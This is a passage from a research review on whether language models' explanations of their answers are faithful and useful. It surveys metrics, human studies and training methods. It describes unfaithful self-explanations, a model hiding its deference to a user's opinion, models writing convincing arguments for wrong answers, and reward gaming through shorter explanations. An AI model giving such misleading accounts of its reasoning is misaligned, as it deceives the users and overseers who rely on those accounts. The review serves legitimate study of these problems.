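3. An evaluator learns to predict the correct label from the question and all versions of the rationale. A penalty pushes it towards a way of predicting that works equally well on every version, so it learns to ignore the words that vary.

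The score is the average rise in the log probability of the correct label compared with a model that sees only the question. Jiang and colleagues tested it on StrategyQA. The human rationale for a question about Chuck Norris and horse riding lists three facts: Norris is a person, horses are bigger than people, and people can ride horses.

| Score | Human facts | Human facts plus the answer | Question and answer restated | Answer only |
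|---|---|---|---|---|
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
| Wiegreffe and colleagues' score | 0.138 | 0.406 | 0.376 | 0.406 |

RORA is the only metric that scores the facts nearly the same with and without the answer and ranks both above the two empty rationales. LAS is undefined in two columns because every rationale there leaks the answer, leaving the non-leaking group empty. On ECQA, where each question has its own answer choices, REV also ranked the rationales sensibly.

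RORA's scores for rationales from four language models had a correlation of 0.36 with people's judgements of whether a rationale supported the label and how much information it added, compared with 0.05 for REV. A rationale can do both even if it is unrelated to how a particular model chose its answer, and neither score tests the model's behaviour beyond that label. Both scores measure how informative a rationale is, which is useful for cleaning a dataset but provides little evidence about faithfulness.

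### Asking about a different question

Leakage matters much less if the simulator has to predict the answer to a different question, because an explanation that just states the original answer is little help. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) calls this newer task counterfactual simulation and the older one forward simulation. In counterfactual simulation, the simulator sees a question, the model's answer and its explanation, then predicts how the model will answer a changed version of the question.

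Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied this to free-text explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When they asked whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca, GPT-4 answered yes. It explained that bacon is pork, which people don't commonly eat in Morocco, a mostly Muslim country. A reader would expect it to answer yes for pork belly too, but it answered no. The explanation isn't obviously false or illogical, so a reader who saw only the first answer would have had no warning of the inconsistency.

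For each explanation on StrategyQA, language models wrote ten related questions. People then judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each one, using their own general knowledge to fill in what it left out. The researchers dropped questions for which it implied no answer. *Precision* is the share of remaining questions on which the implied answer matched the explained model's actual answer. *Generality* is one minus the average similarity between the remaining questions. "Humans do not consume meat" is more general than "Muslims do not consume pork" because it has implications for a wider range of questions.

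On StrategyQA, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. Explanations written before the answer were no more precise overall than those written afterwards. To check the measure, the researchers made models justify an answer they had not chosen. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the measure is sensitive to badly wrong explanations.

Precision was almost uncorrelated (0.012) with how plausible people found an explanation. Disagreement among raters can't explain this, because their plausibility ratings correlated with one another at 0.388. Chen and colleagues therefore warn that training models to write explanations people like may not make those explanations more precise.

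A precision of 80% is hard to interpret, however, because the study did not test how well readers predict answers without explanations. On yes-or-no questions, a reader who sees only the model's first answer might already predict the second one well.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, added a comparison of predictions made before and after seeing the explanations, again on StrategyQA. Accuracy rose by about 0.30 for the weaker of two language model judges and 0.15 for the stronger one. The explanations also helped human participants.

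The size of the gain depended on how the researchers changed the question. One method replaced a word or phrase, for example changing "a car" to "a sports car" in "Could a cheetah outrun a car?", and another added background facts. With the added facts but no explanation, the stronger judge was right 62.7% of the time, which left less room for improvement, while the weaker judge was right 40.5% of the time. The weaker judge's score is below chance for a yes-or-no question, probably because judges could decline to guess. Some of the gain may therefore come from judges guessing more often, rather than more accurately, when they had an explanation.

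### How much of the possible gain?

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, by Harry Mayne, Justin Singh Kang and colleagues, allows for these different starting points by dividing the gain by the largest gain that was possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, the simulators were right 72.5% of the time without explanations and 82.05% with them. The normalised gain is 0.0955/0.275, or about 35%. A gain of 100% would mean that the simulators predicted perfectly with the explanations, and a negative gain would mean that the explanations made their predictions less accurate.

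The study covered 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. Six datasets contain records about people, such as heart patients, bank customers or employees who may leave their jobs, and the seventh contains moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. Every task had two possible answers. Using real, similar records as the changed questions also avoids a difficulty in Chen and colleagues' method. In one of their examples, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights, and the follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. Predicting the model's answer requires knowing its beliefs about dollar bills, which no explanation of the first answer would include.

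Explanations from each of the 18 models helped observers predict that model, on average. The normalised gain ranged from 11% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 37% for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model that scored slightly higher than GPT-5.2. Explanations written for the user helped more than the Qwen models' chains of thought, perhaps because the chains were more than five times as long, which made the relevant points harder to find.

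How much the explanations helped depended heavily on who was predicting. The last column of the table is calculated from the two accuracies.

| Simulator | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 33% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 36% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 24% |
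| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 23% |

The two best simulators gained only about five points, and their gains remain smaller than those of the weaker simulators after normalisation. This is partly because the weaker simulators predicted too many changes of answer. When the model under study had kept its answer, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a switch 39% of the time without an explanation and 20% with one. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 17% and 12%. Explanations thus partly correct a simulator's tendency to overpredict switches, and an even better simulator might gain less from them.

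For 5% to 15% of pairs, depending on the model, all five simulators were wrong after reading the explanation. Mayne's team call these explanations highly misleading. That label is a little too strong, because the count can include pairs the simulators already had wrong, where the explanation may only have failed to correct a mistake.

Randomness in the models' answers explains some of the remaining errors. To estimate how many, the researchers ran Qwen3-32B repeatedly and calculated how well a simulator would do if it always predicted the model's most common answer. That simulator would have a normalised gain of 78%, compared with 36% using the explanations, so most of the shortfall has another cause.

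### Does a model know something that outsiders don't?

Any sensible explanation might help a simulator, regardless of its source, by drawing attention to the features that usually matter. To test this, Mayne's team replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the normalised gain for the three best models in each family.

| Model family | Own explanations | Another family's explanations | Difference in points |
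|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In every family, a model's own explanations helped simulators predict its answers better than other models' explanations did, even when the other models were stronger. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2's explanation focused on her short time at the company, while Claude's listed several factors, including her low salary and education. In the changed record, she had more education and had been there longer. All five simulators predicted GPT-5.2's new answer correctly from its own explanation and wrongly from Claude's.

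The researchers attribute the difference to privileged access, meaning that a model can use information about itself that an outside observer lacks. The difference is real but small. Another model's explanation provides 88% to 95% of the benefit, so these explanations are useful mostly because they contain general knowledge of the subject, such as heart disease or job turnover.

The experiment also leaves open whether an outsider could have done as well. In the substitute explanations, Claude was explaining its own decision, which happened to be the same as GPT-5.2's, rather than trying to explain GPT-5.2's. A fairer test would use an observer that first studied a few hundred of GPT-5.2's answers and then explained the new one. Mayne's team conclude that self-explanations contain information that cannot be derived from a model's inputs and outputs, but they didn't test an observer that had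 tried to derive it.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) sets the stricter standard that a model should judge itself more accurately than another model can with the same outside information. In its test, each model wrote a sentence and judged whether its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words, had been high or low. Other models judged the same sentence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that models predicted their own temperature no better than they predicted that of other models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar failure with grammar. Models' judgments of whether a sentence was grammatical matched the probabilities they gave to sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

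There is also contrary evidence, mostly from models with special training. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites Binder and colleagues, who trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and found signs that it used information unavailable from its behaviour alone. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that trained models described their own internal processes more accurately than other models did, even when the other models were more capable. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) attributes this advantage to how the models are built. A model already works with its own internal vectors, whereas another model first has to learn to translate them. The advantage is still real under this explanation, and its cause may not matter to someone who only wants accurate explanations.

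Contrary to Mayne's team, Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that language models have no access to the processes that produce their outputs, because a model generates an explanation the same way it generates an answer, without any further information about how the answer arose. They go too far in ruling out such access. While a model writes an explanation, it can draw on vectors that it computed when it read the question and gave the answer, and these may contain traces of how it decided. Experiments are needed to test whether it uses them for that purpose.

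The small advantage in Mayne's study doesn't require introspection. GPT-5.2 may give a lot of weight to length of service both when it decides whether people will leave their jobs and when it explains those decisions. Its explanation would then match its decisions better than an explanation from Claude would, just as a manager's stated views on hiring predict that manager's choices better than a colleague's views do. If so, self-explanations should be most reliable for a model's usual habits and least reliable when something unusual, such as a hint planted in the prompt, changes a single decision, which is when an overseer most needs them.

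### Other tasks, and other causes

The positive results come mainly from short records with a few labelled features and two possible answers. On the moral dilemmas, the average normalised gain was only 6%, compared with 43% on diabetes records, and explanations from all four Gemma 3 models made prediction worse (−30% for Gemma 3 12B). On questions about social stereotypes, such as whether a professor or a truck driver is incompetent, the gains were 9% for Qwen3-32B and 3% for Gemma 3 27B. People might most want to check a model's reasons on moral and social judgements like these.

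Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, moved the test to ordinary chatbot conversations. An AI agent looked for odd behaviour in a model's responses, edited the prompt to find the cause, and sampled the model again after each edit. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in one of 30. Another model then had to predict which edits would change the behaviour.

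Three tools that read a model's internal activity did not improve these predictions. Their output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other. Training models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour made them better at it, but training them to write explanations of that behaviour gave mixed results. The researchers chose unexpected cases, which are harder than typical medical records, but unexpected behaviour also most needs explaining. They sampled each prompt 30 times and counted an edit as effective only if it changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, so chance had less influence than in a study with one answer per question.

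An explanation can help an observer predict a model's answers even if it names the wrong cause, because features in real records tend to change together. Suppose a model diagnoses heart disease from blood pressure, but its explanations cite age. If the older patients in the data also have higher blood pressure, an observer who relies on the explanations will often predict correctly. Changing blood pressure alone would expose the error, but Mayne's team used only real records.

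Karvonen and colleagues state that their explanations are claims about a model's behaviour, not its internal computation. That is enough for some purposes. A loan applicant, for example, mainly wants to know what would change the decision. But an explanation can predict behaviour and still completely misdescribe the computation. Claude claimed to have added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, which is not how it computed the sum. Someone who had never learned addition could use that account to predict Claude's answers to other sums, so it would score highly on simulatability despite being false.

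## Do rationales help people catch a model's mistakes?

A manager who can predict which applicants a hiring model will reject still has to judge whether the rejections are right. Sun uses "utility" to mean how much an explanation helps someone reach a goal, and treats it as separate from plausibility and faithfulness. People may want to finish a task faster, predict the model's output, or notice when it is wrong, and a rationale can help with one of these goals while hindering another. For example, someone who labels film reviews by reading only the highlighted sentences will work faster than someone who reads whole reviews, but won't see a sentence that the model wrongly ignored.

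### Reading the rationale instead of the text

When Jain and colleagues introduced FRESH, they also had people do the predictor's task. Crowd workers read only an extract from a film review and chose the label, or read only an extract from a MultiRC passage and decided whether an answer to a question was correct. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 4. Each task used 100 texts, and three workers judged each extract. The table shows the accuracy of their majority vote.

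| Extract | Film reviews: accuracy | Film reviews: confidence | MultiRC: accuracy | MultiRC: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rationale | 99% | 3.44 | 87% | 3.50 |
| FRESH, one run of words | 92% | 3.31 | 69% | 2.78 |
| Lei and colleagues' design, one run | 88% | 3.39 | 57% | 2.90 |
| Random run | 84% | 3.18 | 65% | 2.85 |
| FRESH, scattered words | 87% | 3.23 | 65% | 2.60 |
| Lei and colleagues' design, scattered words | 84% | 2.97 | 66% | 2.45 |
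| Random scattered words | 65% | 2.09 | 58% | 2.56 |

People labelled 92% of reviews correctly from FRESH's extracts, which were about 30% of the text. But they labelled 84% correctly from a random run of words, probably because reviewers repeat their verdict. FRESH's extracts improved accuracy over random ones by only eight points on reviews and four on MultiRC, and with 100 texts some of that could be chance. Jain and colleagues note that people take much longer to read full documents, but they don't report how much time the extracts saved.

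Workers' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. On MultiRC, they were least accurate with the extracts from Lei and colleagues' design, yet they were more confident with those extracts than with any others except the human rationales. The workers never saw a model's prediction, so the study doesn't show whether they would have caught a wrong one.

### Predicting where the model goes wrong

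In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested 32 undergraduates with at least one course in computer science or statistics. One model classified the sentiment of film-review excerpts, and another predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000. The students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs on new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted again. In a second test, they predicted the model's output on an edited version of an input, with and without an explanation of the original output.

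The researchers balanced the cases the model got right and wrong, so students couldn't succeed just by giving the correct answer. This makes the test relevant to catching mistakes, because a student who can judge a review's sentiment and also predict the model's label knows when the model will be wrong.

On film reviews, students predicted 62.7% of outputs correctly without explanations. LIME raised this by 1.0 point, and the best of the five kinds of explanation, which combined the other four, raised it by 3.8. Neither gain was statistically significant. On income records, LIME raised accuracy by 11.3 points. A method that compares each case with a typical example raised accuracy on the edited inputs by 9.5 points. These were the only two significant results among 20 comparisons, where chance alone would produce about one. But the margins of error were around ten points either way, so the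 other methods could still have moderate benefits. The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped.

### Deciding with the model's help

Many earlier studies had found that people made better decisions when a model explained its recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the model alone would have done even better in those studies. In one, people recognised deceptive hotel reviews 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the model's help, while the model alone reached 87.0%. When the model is more accurate than people, anything that makes them agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, even if it doesn't help them notice any of the model's errors.

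Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally good. The model was right on 84% of 50 beer reviews, 84% of 50 book reviews, and 65% of 20 questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. About 100 crowd workers per condition saw the model's answer and its confidence, with or without an explanation. For the reviews, the explanations were highlights chosen by LIME or a researcher. For the LSAT questions, they were short written arguments. A researcher condensed these from a test-preparation book but made up the ones for wrong answers.

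On beer reviews, people were 82% accurate alone, 89% accurate when they saw the model's answer and confidence, and 88% accurate when LIME's highlights for that answer were added. No explanation significantly improved accuracy over showing just the answer and confidence in any of the three tasks. For beer and the LSAT, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects offset each other in the average. Since the model was wrong on only eight of the 50 beer reviews, a loss of ten points on those eight would cancel a gain of about two points on the other 42.

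With book reviews, however, highlights improved accuracy by 5% even when the model was wrong. Most people could label those reviews correctly without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing obvious mistakes taught them to rely on the model less.

They also tried highlighting evidence for the other label whenever the model's confidence was low. People then agreed with these low-confidence answers less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly, since someone who rejects a wrong answer still has to find the right one. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw a version of these highlights made by a researcher called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the model's confidence.

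In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied written rationales from GPT-3 and two versions of T5. They had five people answer each question before and after reading a model's rationale, and took the majority answer.

| Majority answer | StrategyQA | OpenBookQA (science questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before the rationale, right after | 17.8% | 15.3% |
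| Right before and after | 47.2% | 29.9% |
| Wrong after | 35.0% | 54.9% |

Joshi and colleagues describe many of the rationales in the last row as misleading. But that row combines people whom the rationale misled with people who were already wrong before seeing it, so these figures don't show whether the rationales did more good than harm. On StrategyQA, the rationales did more harm than good if they misled people in over half of that row's cases.

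A model's accuracy had almost no relation to whether its rationales helped people. Leaving aside the larger version of T5, GPT-3 was less accurate on StrategyQA than the fully trained T5 (60.0% against 67.0%), but its rationales corrected people more often (20.3% against 15.1%). False rationales could also help. One question was whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance, a movement of the 1920s. The rationale wrongly dated the movement to the late 1600s and Capone's birth to 1888, but people who read it changed their answer to yes, which was correct.

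### Persuasive arguments for wrong answers

Several studies have asked newer language models, which write more fluently, to defend wrong answers. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) chose the second-best answer to each of 500 ECQA questions and told models to convince readers that it was "definitely correct". Crowd workers rated how convincing the answer was before and after reading the explanation, choosing 1, 3 or 5. The average rating rose from 2.96 to 3.53 with GPT-4's explanations, from 3.66 to 3.72 with Claude's, and from 3.74 to 3.84 with GPT-3.5's.

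All three rises were statistically significant, but only GPT-4's was substantial. The starting ratings differed by up to 0.78 before anyone had read an explanation, so the three groups of ratings aren't comparable, and the study is weak evidence about which model persuades best.

The explanations often addressed a different question from the one in the task. For one pair of sentences about two boys throwing pebbles into water, the correct label was entailment. GPT-4's explanation for choosing "neutral" was that the hypothesis left out details such as the boys' clothes, but such omissions don't affect whether the hypothesis follows from the premise.

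In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue for and against one right and one wrong answer to each of 100 questions. The questions came from CommonsenseQA and Social IQa, which covers everyday social situations. For example, "bedroom" was one answer to a question about where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. GPT-4o's argument for it was that a bedroom is private, and its argument against it was that people often share one. Crowd workers gave 3,000 ratings of the answers' plausibility, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study.

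| Arguments shown | Social IQa: right answer | Social IQa: wrong answer | CommonsenseQA: right answer | CommonsenseQA: wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.11 | 2.34 | 4.35 | 2.41 |
| For the answer | 3.84 | 2.81 | 3.91 | 2.86 |
| Against the answer | 2.72 | 1.85 | 3.28 | 1.96 |
| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 3.70 | 2.24 |

Arguments in favour raised the plausibility ratings of wrong answers by almost half a point but lowered those of right answers. Palta and colleagues suggest that defending something obvious makes people doubt it. The raters in the new study may also have preferred the middle of the scale. That preference would not explain why wrong answers in the study scored 0.96 and 0.90 points higher with an argument for them than with one against them, so the arguments did sway people. Right answers with a supporting argument still scored about a point higher than wrong answers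 with one.

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, report a more alarming result: when people based their trust on an AI's explanation, they trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones. Each of 205 participants saw 40 exam questions with an AI's answer and explanation. Ten answers were right and 30 were wrong. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the explanations in assigned styles, and the researchers removed those that seemed least trustworthy. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and gave the reason for each rating. They cited the explanation about 65% of the time, and in those cases average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones.

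That near-equality partly results from how the researchers divided the ratings. Someone who sees through a bad explanation is likely to credit their own knowledge instead, and in the ratings where participants credited their own knowledge, trust was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. Across all ratings, trust was about 0.37 points higher for right answers on a seven-point scale. Participants could therefore tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but such a small difference offers little protection against the model's mistakes.

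People were better at distrusting wrong answers when they could judge the answers for themselves. On easy questions, they trusted wrong answers much less than right ones (3.69 against 4.98). On hard questions, they trusted wrong answers slightly more. They also trusted wrong answers more in biology and medicine (5.10 against 4.76), but a full point less in mathematics and logic. The most persuasive explanations cited sources or statistics in a neutral tone.

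In all three studies, a model was told which answer to defend, rather than explaining its own mistake. Fan and colleagues measured only stated trust, not whether people would have acted on the answer. Most of the answers in their study were also wrong, and people may be less suspicious of a system that is usually right.

### When people can check the evidence

In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 participants each assessed eight factual claims with help from Qwen2.5-14B, which got half of them wrong. On one screen, they saw the model's verdict and its certainty, and could open the two documents it had used as evidence. One group got no further explanation, another read why the model had reached its verdict, and a third read why it was certain or uncertain. All participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

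| Explanation | Used correct predictions | Used wrong predictions | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Of the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

Participants used correct predictions about twice as often as wrong ones, whether or not they had an explanation. The groups showed no statistically significant differences in how often they accepted wrong predictions. This result is more encouraging than those for beer reviews and LSAT questions, where explanations made people worse at handling a model's errors. One participant wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic."

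Warren and colleagues credit access to evidence for this result, which is plausible, since participants reported using the evidence more than any other information. But every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show what would have happened without it. People who received an explanation were also much less likely to open all the documents. That saves time when the explanation is accurate, but a reader who skips a document can't notice that the explanation misreports it. Access to the documents also doesn't remove the problem of persuasive style. The researchers had hidden each document's source, and some participants took statistics as a sign of a respectable one.

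### Judging explanations by the action they support

Herrewijnen and colleagues propose judging self-explanations by their actionability, meaning whether they help people make informed decisions and act on them. They suggest three uses. A language model could put the output of a more technical explanation method into plain words. It could give a decision-maker arguments to weigh, such as the clinical evidence for and against each possible diagnosis, and leave the diagnosis to the doctor. Several models could also generate arguments for different views before a person decides.

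To evaluate these uses, they recommend experiments that compare decisions made with and without explanations, measuring accuracy, time, workload and how often people wrongly override the system. They ran none themselves, but the earlier studies give some idea of what to expect. Bansal and colleagues compared accuracy in this way and found that explanations added no benefit beyond showing the model's confidence. In Palta and colleagues' study, reading arguments on both sides reduced the lead of right answers over wrong ones from 1.77 to 0.97 points on Social IQa, and from 1.94 to 1.46 on CommonsenseQA. That is discouraging for using models as advocates, at least on questions people can already answer. The evidence is more hopeful for harder questions. Fan and colleagues cite work by Khan and colleagues in which people identified models' errors by reading debates between two language models,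 even on tasks beyond the readers' expertise.

Herrewijnen and colleagues qualify their proposal by saying that an unfaithful explanation "cannot be safely acted upon". Whether this is true depends on the action. If a model points a doctor to a fracture on a scan, the doctor can look at the scan and treat the fracture, even if the model reached its diagnosis in some other way. The doctor only needs the explanation to be true of the patient. A developer debugging the model needs it to accurately describe how the model reached its answer, and can't check that from the input alone.

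So the condition is right in the developer's case, but it is hard to meet because Herrewijnen and colleagues reject the existing faithfulness tests and offer guidelines for better ones without a tested replacement.

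## Can a model be trained to explain itself more faithfully?

A test that detects unfaithful explanations can also serve as a training signal. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* tried this in 2020 by making training a game between two models. One model answers questions and writes rationales, and the other is the simulator. The first model is rewarded when the simulator succeeds with the input and the rationale together, and penalised when the rationale alone is enough. If x is the input, z the rationale and y the first model's own answer, the game adds this term to the usual losses:

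−α log p(y | x, z) + (1 − α) log p(y | z)

Here p is the simulator's probability and α sets the balance between reward and penalty. With α = 0.5, if "The answer is exhaustion" makes the simulator 95% confident with or without the question, the two parts cancel and the term is 0. If a rationale makes the simulator 90% confident with the question but only 30% confident without it, the term is −0.55, which is better because training minimises the term.

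Choosing the words of a written rationale blocks gradients, just as selecting words from a review does. Hase's team tried two methods separately to train the model despite this, REINFORCE and treating the choice as smooth when computing the gradient. The table shows the leakage-adjusted scores, where higher is better.

| Who writes the rationale, and how | SNLI: no game | SNLI: smooth gradient | SNLI: REINFORCE | CommonsenseQA: no game | CommonsenseQA: smooth gradient | CommonsenseQA: REINFORCE |
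|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, without conditioning on its label | −15.83 | −10.08 | −10.80 | −7.07 | −6.32 | −5.04 |
| One model, for the label it chose | 4.34 | 3.03 | −0.61 | −1.31 | 3.08 | −9.15 |

With the smooth gradient, the share of leaking rationales on CommonsenseQA fell from 85.6% to 75.2% for the model that explains its chosen label. Only one of the four score changes under this method was statistically significant, a rise from −15.83 to −10.08, which left the score negative. REINFORCE training was unstable.

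The penalty also discourages good rationales that include the answer, such as the one about exhausted runners. Because the two models train together, they could start using words in ways that people don't, much as a selector and predictor can develop a code.

### Learning from deleted words

Doi and colleagues did without a simulator and trained Tulu 2 to name the words that it had usually failed to name:

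1. Using the same erasure method as in their test of the untrained model, the researchers find the word that matters most to its answer.
2. They turn that word into a model explanation in one of three styles. The model has to list the word, redact it from the text, or replace it with a word that would change the answer.
3. The model trains on 50,000 such explanations, mixed with 10,000 examples from its earlier training so that it doesn't forget other skills.

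The table shows how often editing a new text as the explanation indicated changed the answer of the 13-billion-parameter version, before and after training.

| Style | Sentiment | SNLI | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the word | 14.0% → 25.5% | 17.7% → 29.9% | 18.5% → 28.1% |
| Redact the word | 11.0% → 20.4% | 31.7% → 30.6% | 14.9% → 26.5% |
| Replace the word | 30.3% → 59.5% | 24.3% → 19.2% | 4.9% → 41.7% |

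Across both model sizes, 15 of 18 scores rose. When the smaller model listed words for sentiment, its score rose from 12.0% to 30.0%, close to erasure's own score of 34.2% on a sample of the training texts. Training on correct labels instead of explanations mostly had little effect or lowered the scores.

Some of the improvement carried over to new settings. After learning to list one word for sentiment, the larger model also did better when it could list several (43.5%, up from 23.4%). It gained 7.2 points on SNLI and 4.4 on AG News without training on either, and it improved at redacting and replacing words. The gains from training models to redact or replace words did not transfer reliably to new tasks.

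Doi and colleagues considered whether the models had only learned a trick for passing the test. A model trained on sentiment named words like "hate" and "not" when classifying sentiment, but "Iraq" and "Google" when classifying news. This rules out a fixed list of words, but it does not rule out that the model names whichever word is most typical of a topic. The training may also have made the answers easier to change. Learning to list words on AG News cut the larger model's accuracy from 81.5% to 59.7%, although Doi and colleagues report no significant drop. A less confident model may change its answers whichever word is redacted, so the gains should be compared with the effect of redacting random words.

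*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* avoids this problem by leaving the model under study unchanged and training a copy to explain it. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: A". The copy learned to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer and, if so, what the new answer would be. It was completely right 83.4% of the time, compared with 8.9% for Qwen without this training.

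Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same outcomes, reached only 58.1%. Unlike the other models in Mayne's study, it had learned from the behaviour of the model it was explaining. Its score may also be low because it has less knowledge relevant to the questions.

### Rewarding a model for naming what changed its answer

A model that can predict a hint's effect won't necessarily mention the hint when it explains itself. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) trained for each ability separately. Oana-Maria Camburu, who led e-SNLI, advised the study with Siegel.

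The method turns the insertion test into a reward. In one example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model must decide whether he wants to help or to take credit. The explanation should mention "secretly" if adding that word changes the answer from helping to taking credit, and leave it out if the answer stays the same. The model gets a reward of 1 for following this rule and 0 otherwise. It writes 16 explanations for each prompt, and training favors those with above-average rewards. Half of the insertions in the data change the answer, so always mentioning the insertion gets no more reward than never mentioning it.

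Some insertions were random words and others were opinions, such as a teacher's belief that the answer is A. For random words, the correlation between influence and mention rose from near zero to 0.536 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.404 for Qwen3-8B. If the errors are evenly split, 0.536 means the explanation is right about the insertion roughly 77% of the time. Models trained only to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer learned to do that, but their explanations still left out influential words.

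Cheah and colleagues report correlations of 0.664 and 0.607 for opinions. They give the same two figures for the yes-or-no training, so one pair may be a copying error. The results for random words are safer to rely on.

The improvement carried over to new datasets but hardly to new kinds of insertion. Llama trained on inserted random words reached 0.178 on inserted opinions. Qwen showed no transfer from random words to opinions, and training on opinions didn't help either model with random words. If the models had learned a general rule to report whatever changed their answer, the transfer should have been much stronger.

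Cheah and colleagues also looked for signs that the models were gaming the reward. The models didn't copy more of the prompt, but their explanations became shorter, especially the ones that didn't mention the insertion. A shorter explanation leaves less room to mention a harmless word, and it gives the reader less information.

Before training the model, the researchers also labeled which insertions were influential, but training may have changed the model's decisions. They acknowledge that some of the gain may come from decisions changing to match these labels. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the final scores use the original model's decisions or the trained model's.

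### The simulator returns

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) revived the 2020 game as counterfactual simulation, in which the simulator now has to predict the model's answer to a changed question. The simulator is also a separate model that isn't trained alongside the explainer, which makes a private code between them less likely.

In the main experiments, the original question contains a cue, such as a professor's opinion, and the changed question leaves it out. If the simulator fails after reading the chain of thought, the model rewrites its reasoning to mention the cue's influence, up to ten times, until the simulator succeeds. Training then makes the successful versions more likely and the failed ones less likely.

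In one example, a user asked whether it was morally unacceptable for a woman to eat a donut that her husband was saving, and added that they thought the answer was no. Before training, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, answered "no" without giving the user's opinion as a reason. After training, it first argued for "yes", then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answered "no". The model still deferred to the user, but readers could now see that it did.

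On SNLI, the share of influential cues that the simulator could detect from the reasoning rose from 12% to 87%. False alarms were below 3%, so the model had not just learned to say that every cue influenced its answer. It also improved on six kinds of cue that Hase and Potts had kept out of training.

Other results suggest that the model learned something narrower than how to report its reasons. In a test on Qwen3-235B, the detection score, which combines hits and false alarms, rose from 34% to 72% for cues that favored an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues that argued against one. When Hase and Potts trained on ordinary variations of a question instead of cues, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about two points. On two of four datasets, that gain came from the model's answers becoming more predictable, not from better explanations. Training on cues did not help with ordinary variations,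 or vice versa.

### Does improving one score improve the others?

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, studied whether training a model to do better on one faithfulness test also improves its results on others. Their framework, FaithMATE, samples several chains of thought for each question, scores them with one test, and trains the model on the best one. Some versions also train the model to avoid the worst one. The researchers then apply the other tests to the trained model.

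Four of the tests, from Lanham and colleagues, edit the reasoning by cutting it short, adding a mistake, rewording it or replacing it with dots. A fifth, from Parcalabescu and Frank, compares token contributions. The sixth changes the model's weights rather than the text, making the model "unlearn" the knowledge in one reasoning step. If the answer then changes, the step counts as faithful.

| Training used | Scores on | Cases that improved |
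|---|---|---|
| One editing test | The other editing tests | 96 of 144 |
| One editing test | The unlearning test | 40 of 48 |
| The unlearning test | The editing tests and token contributions | 47 of 55 |

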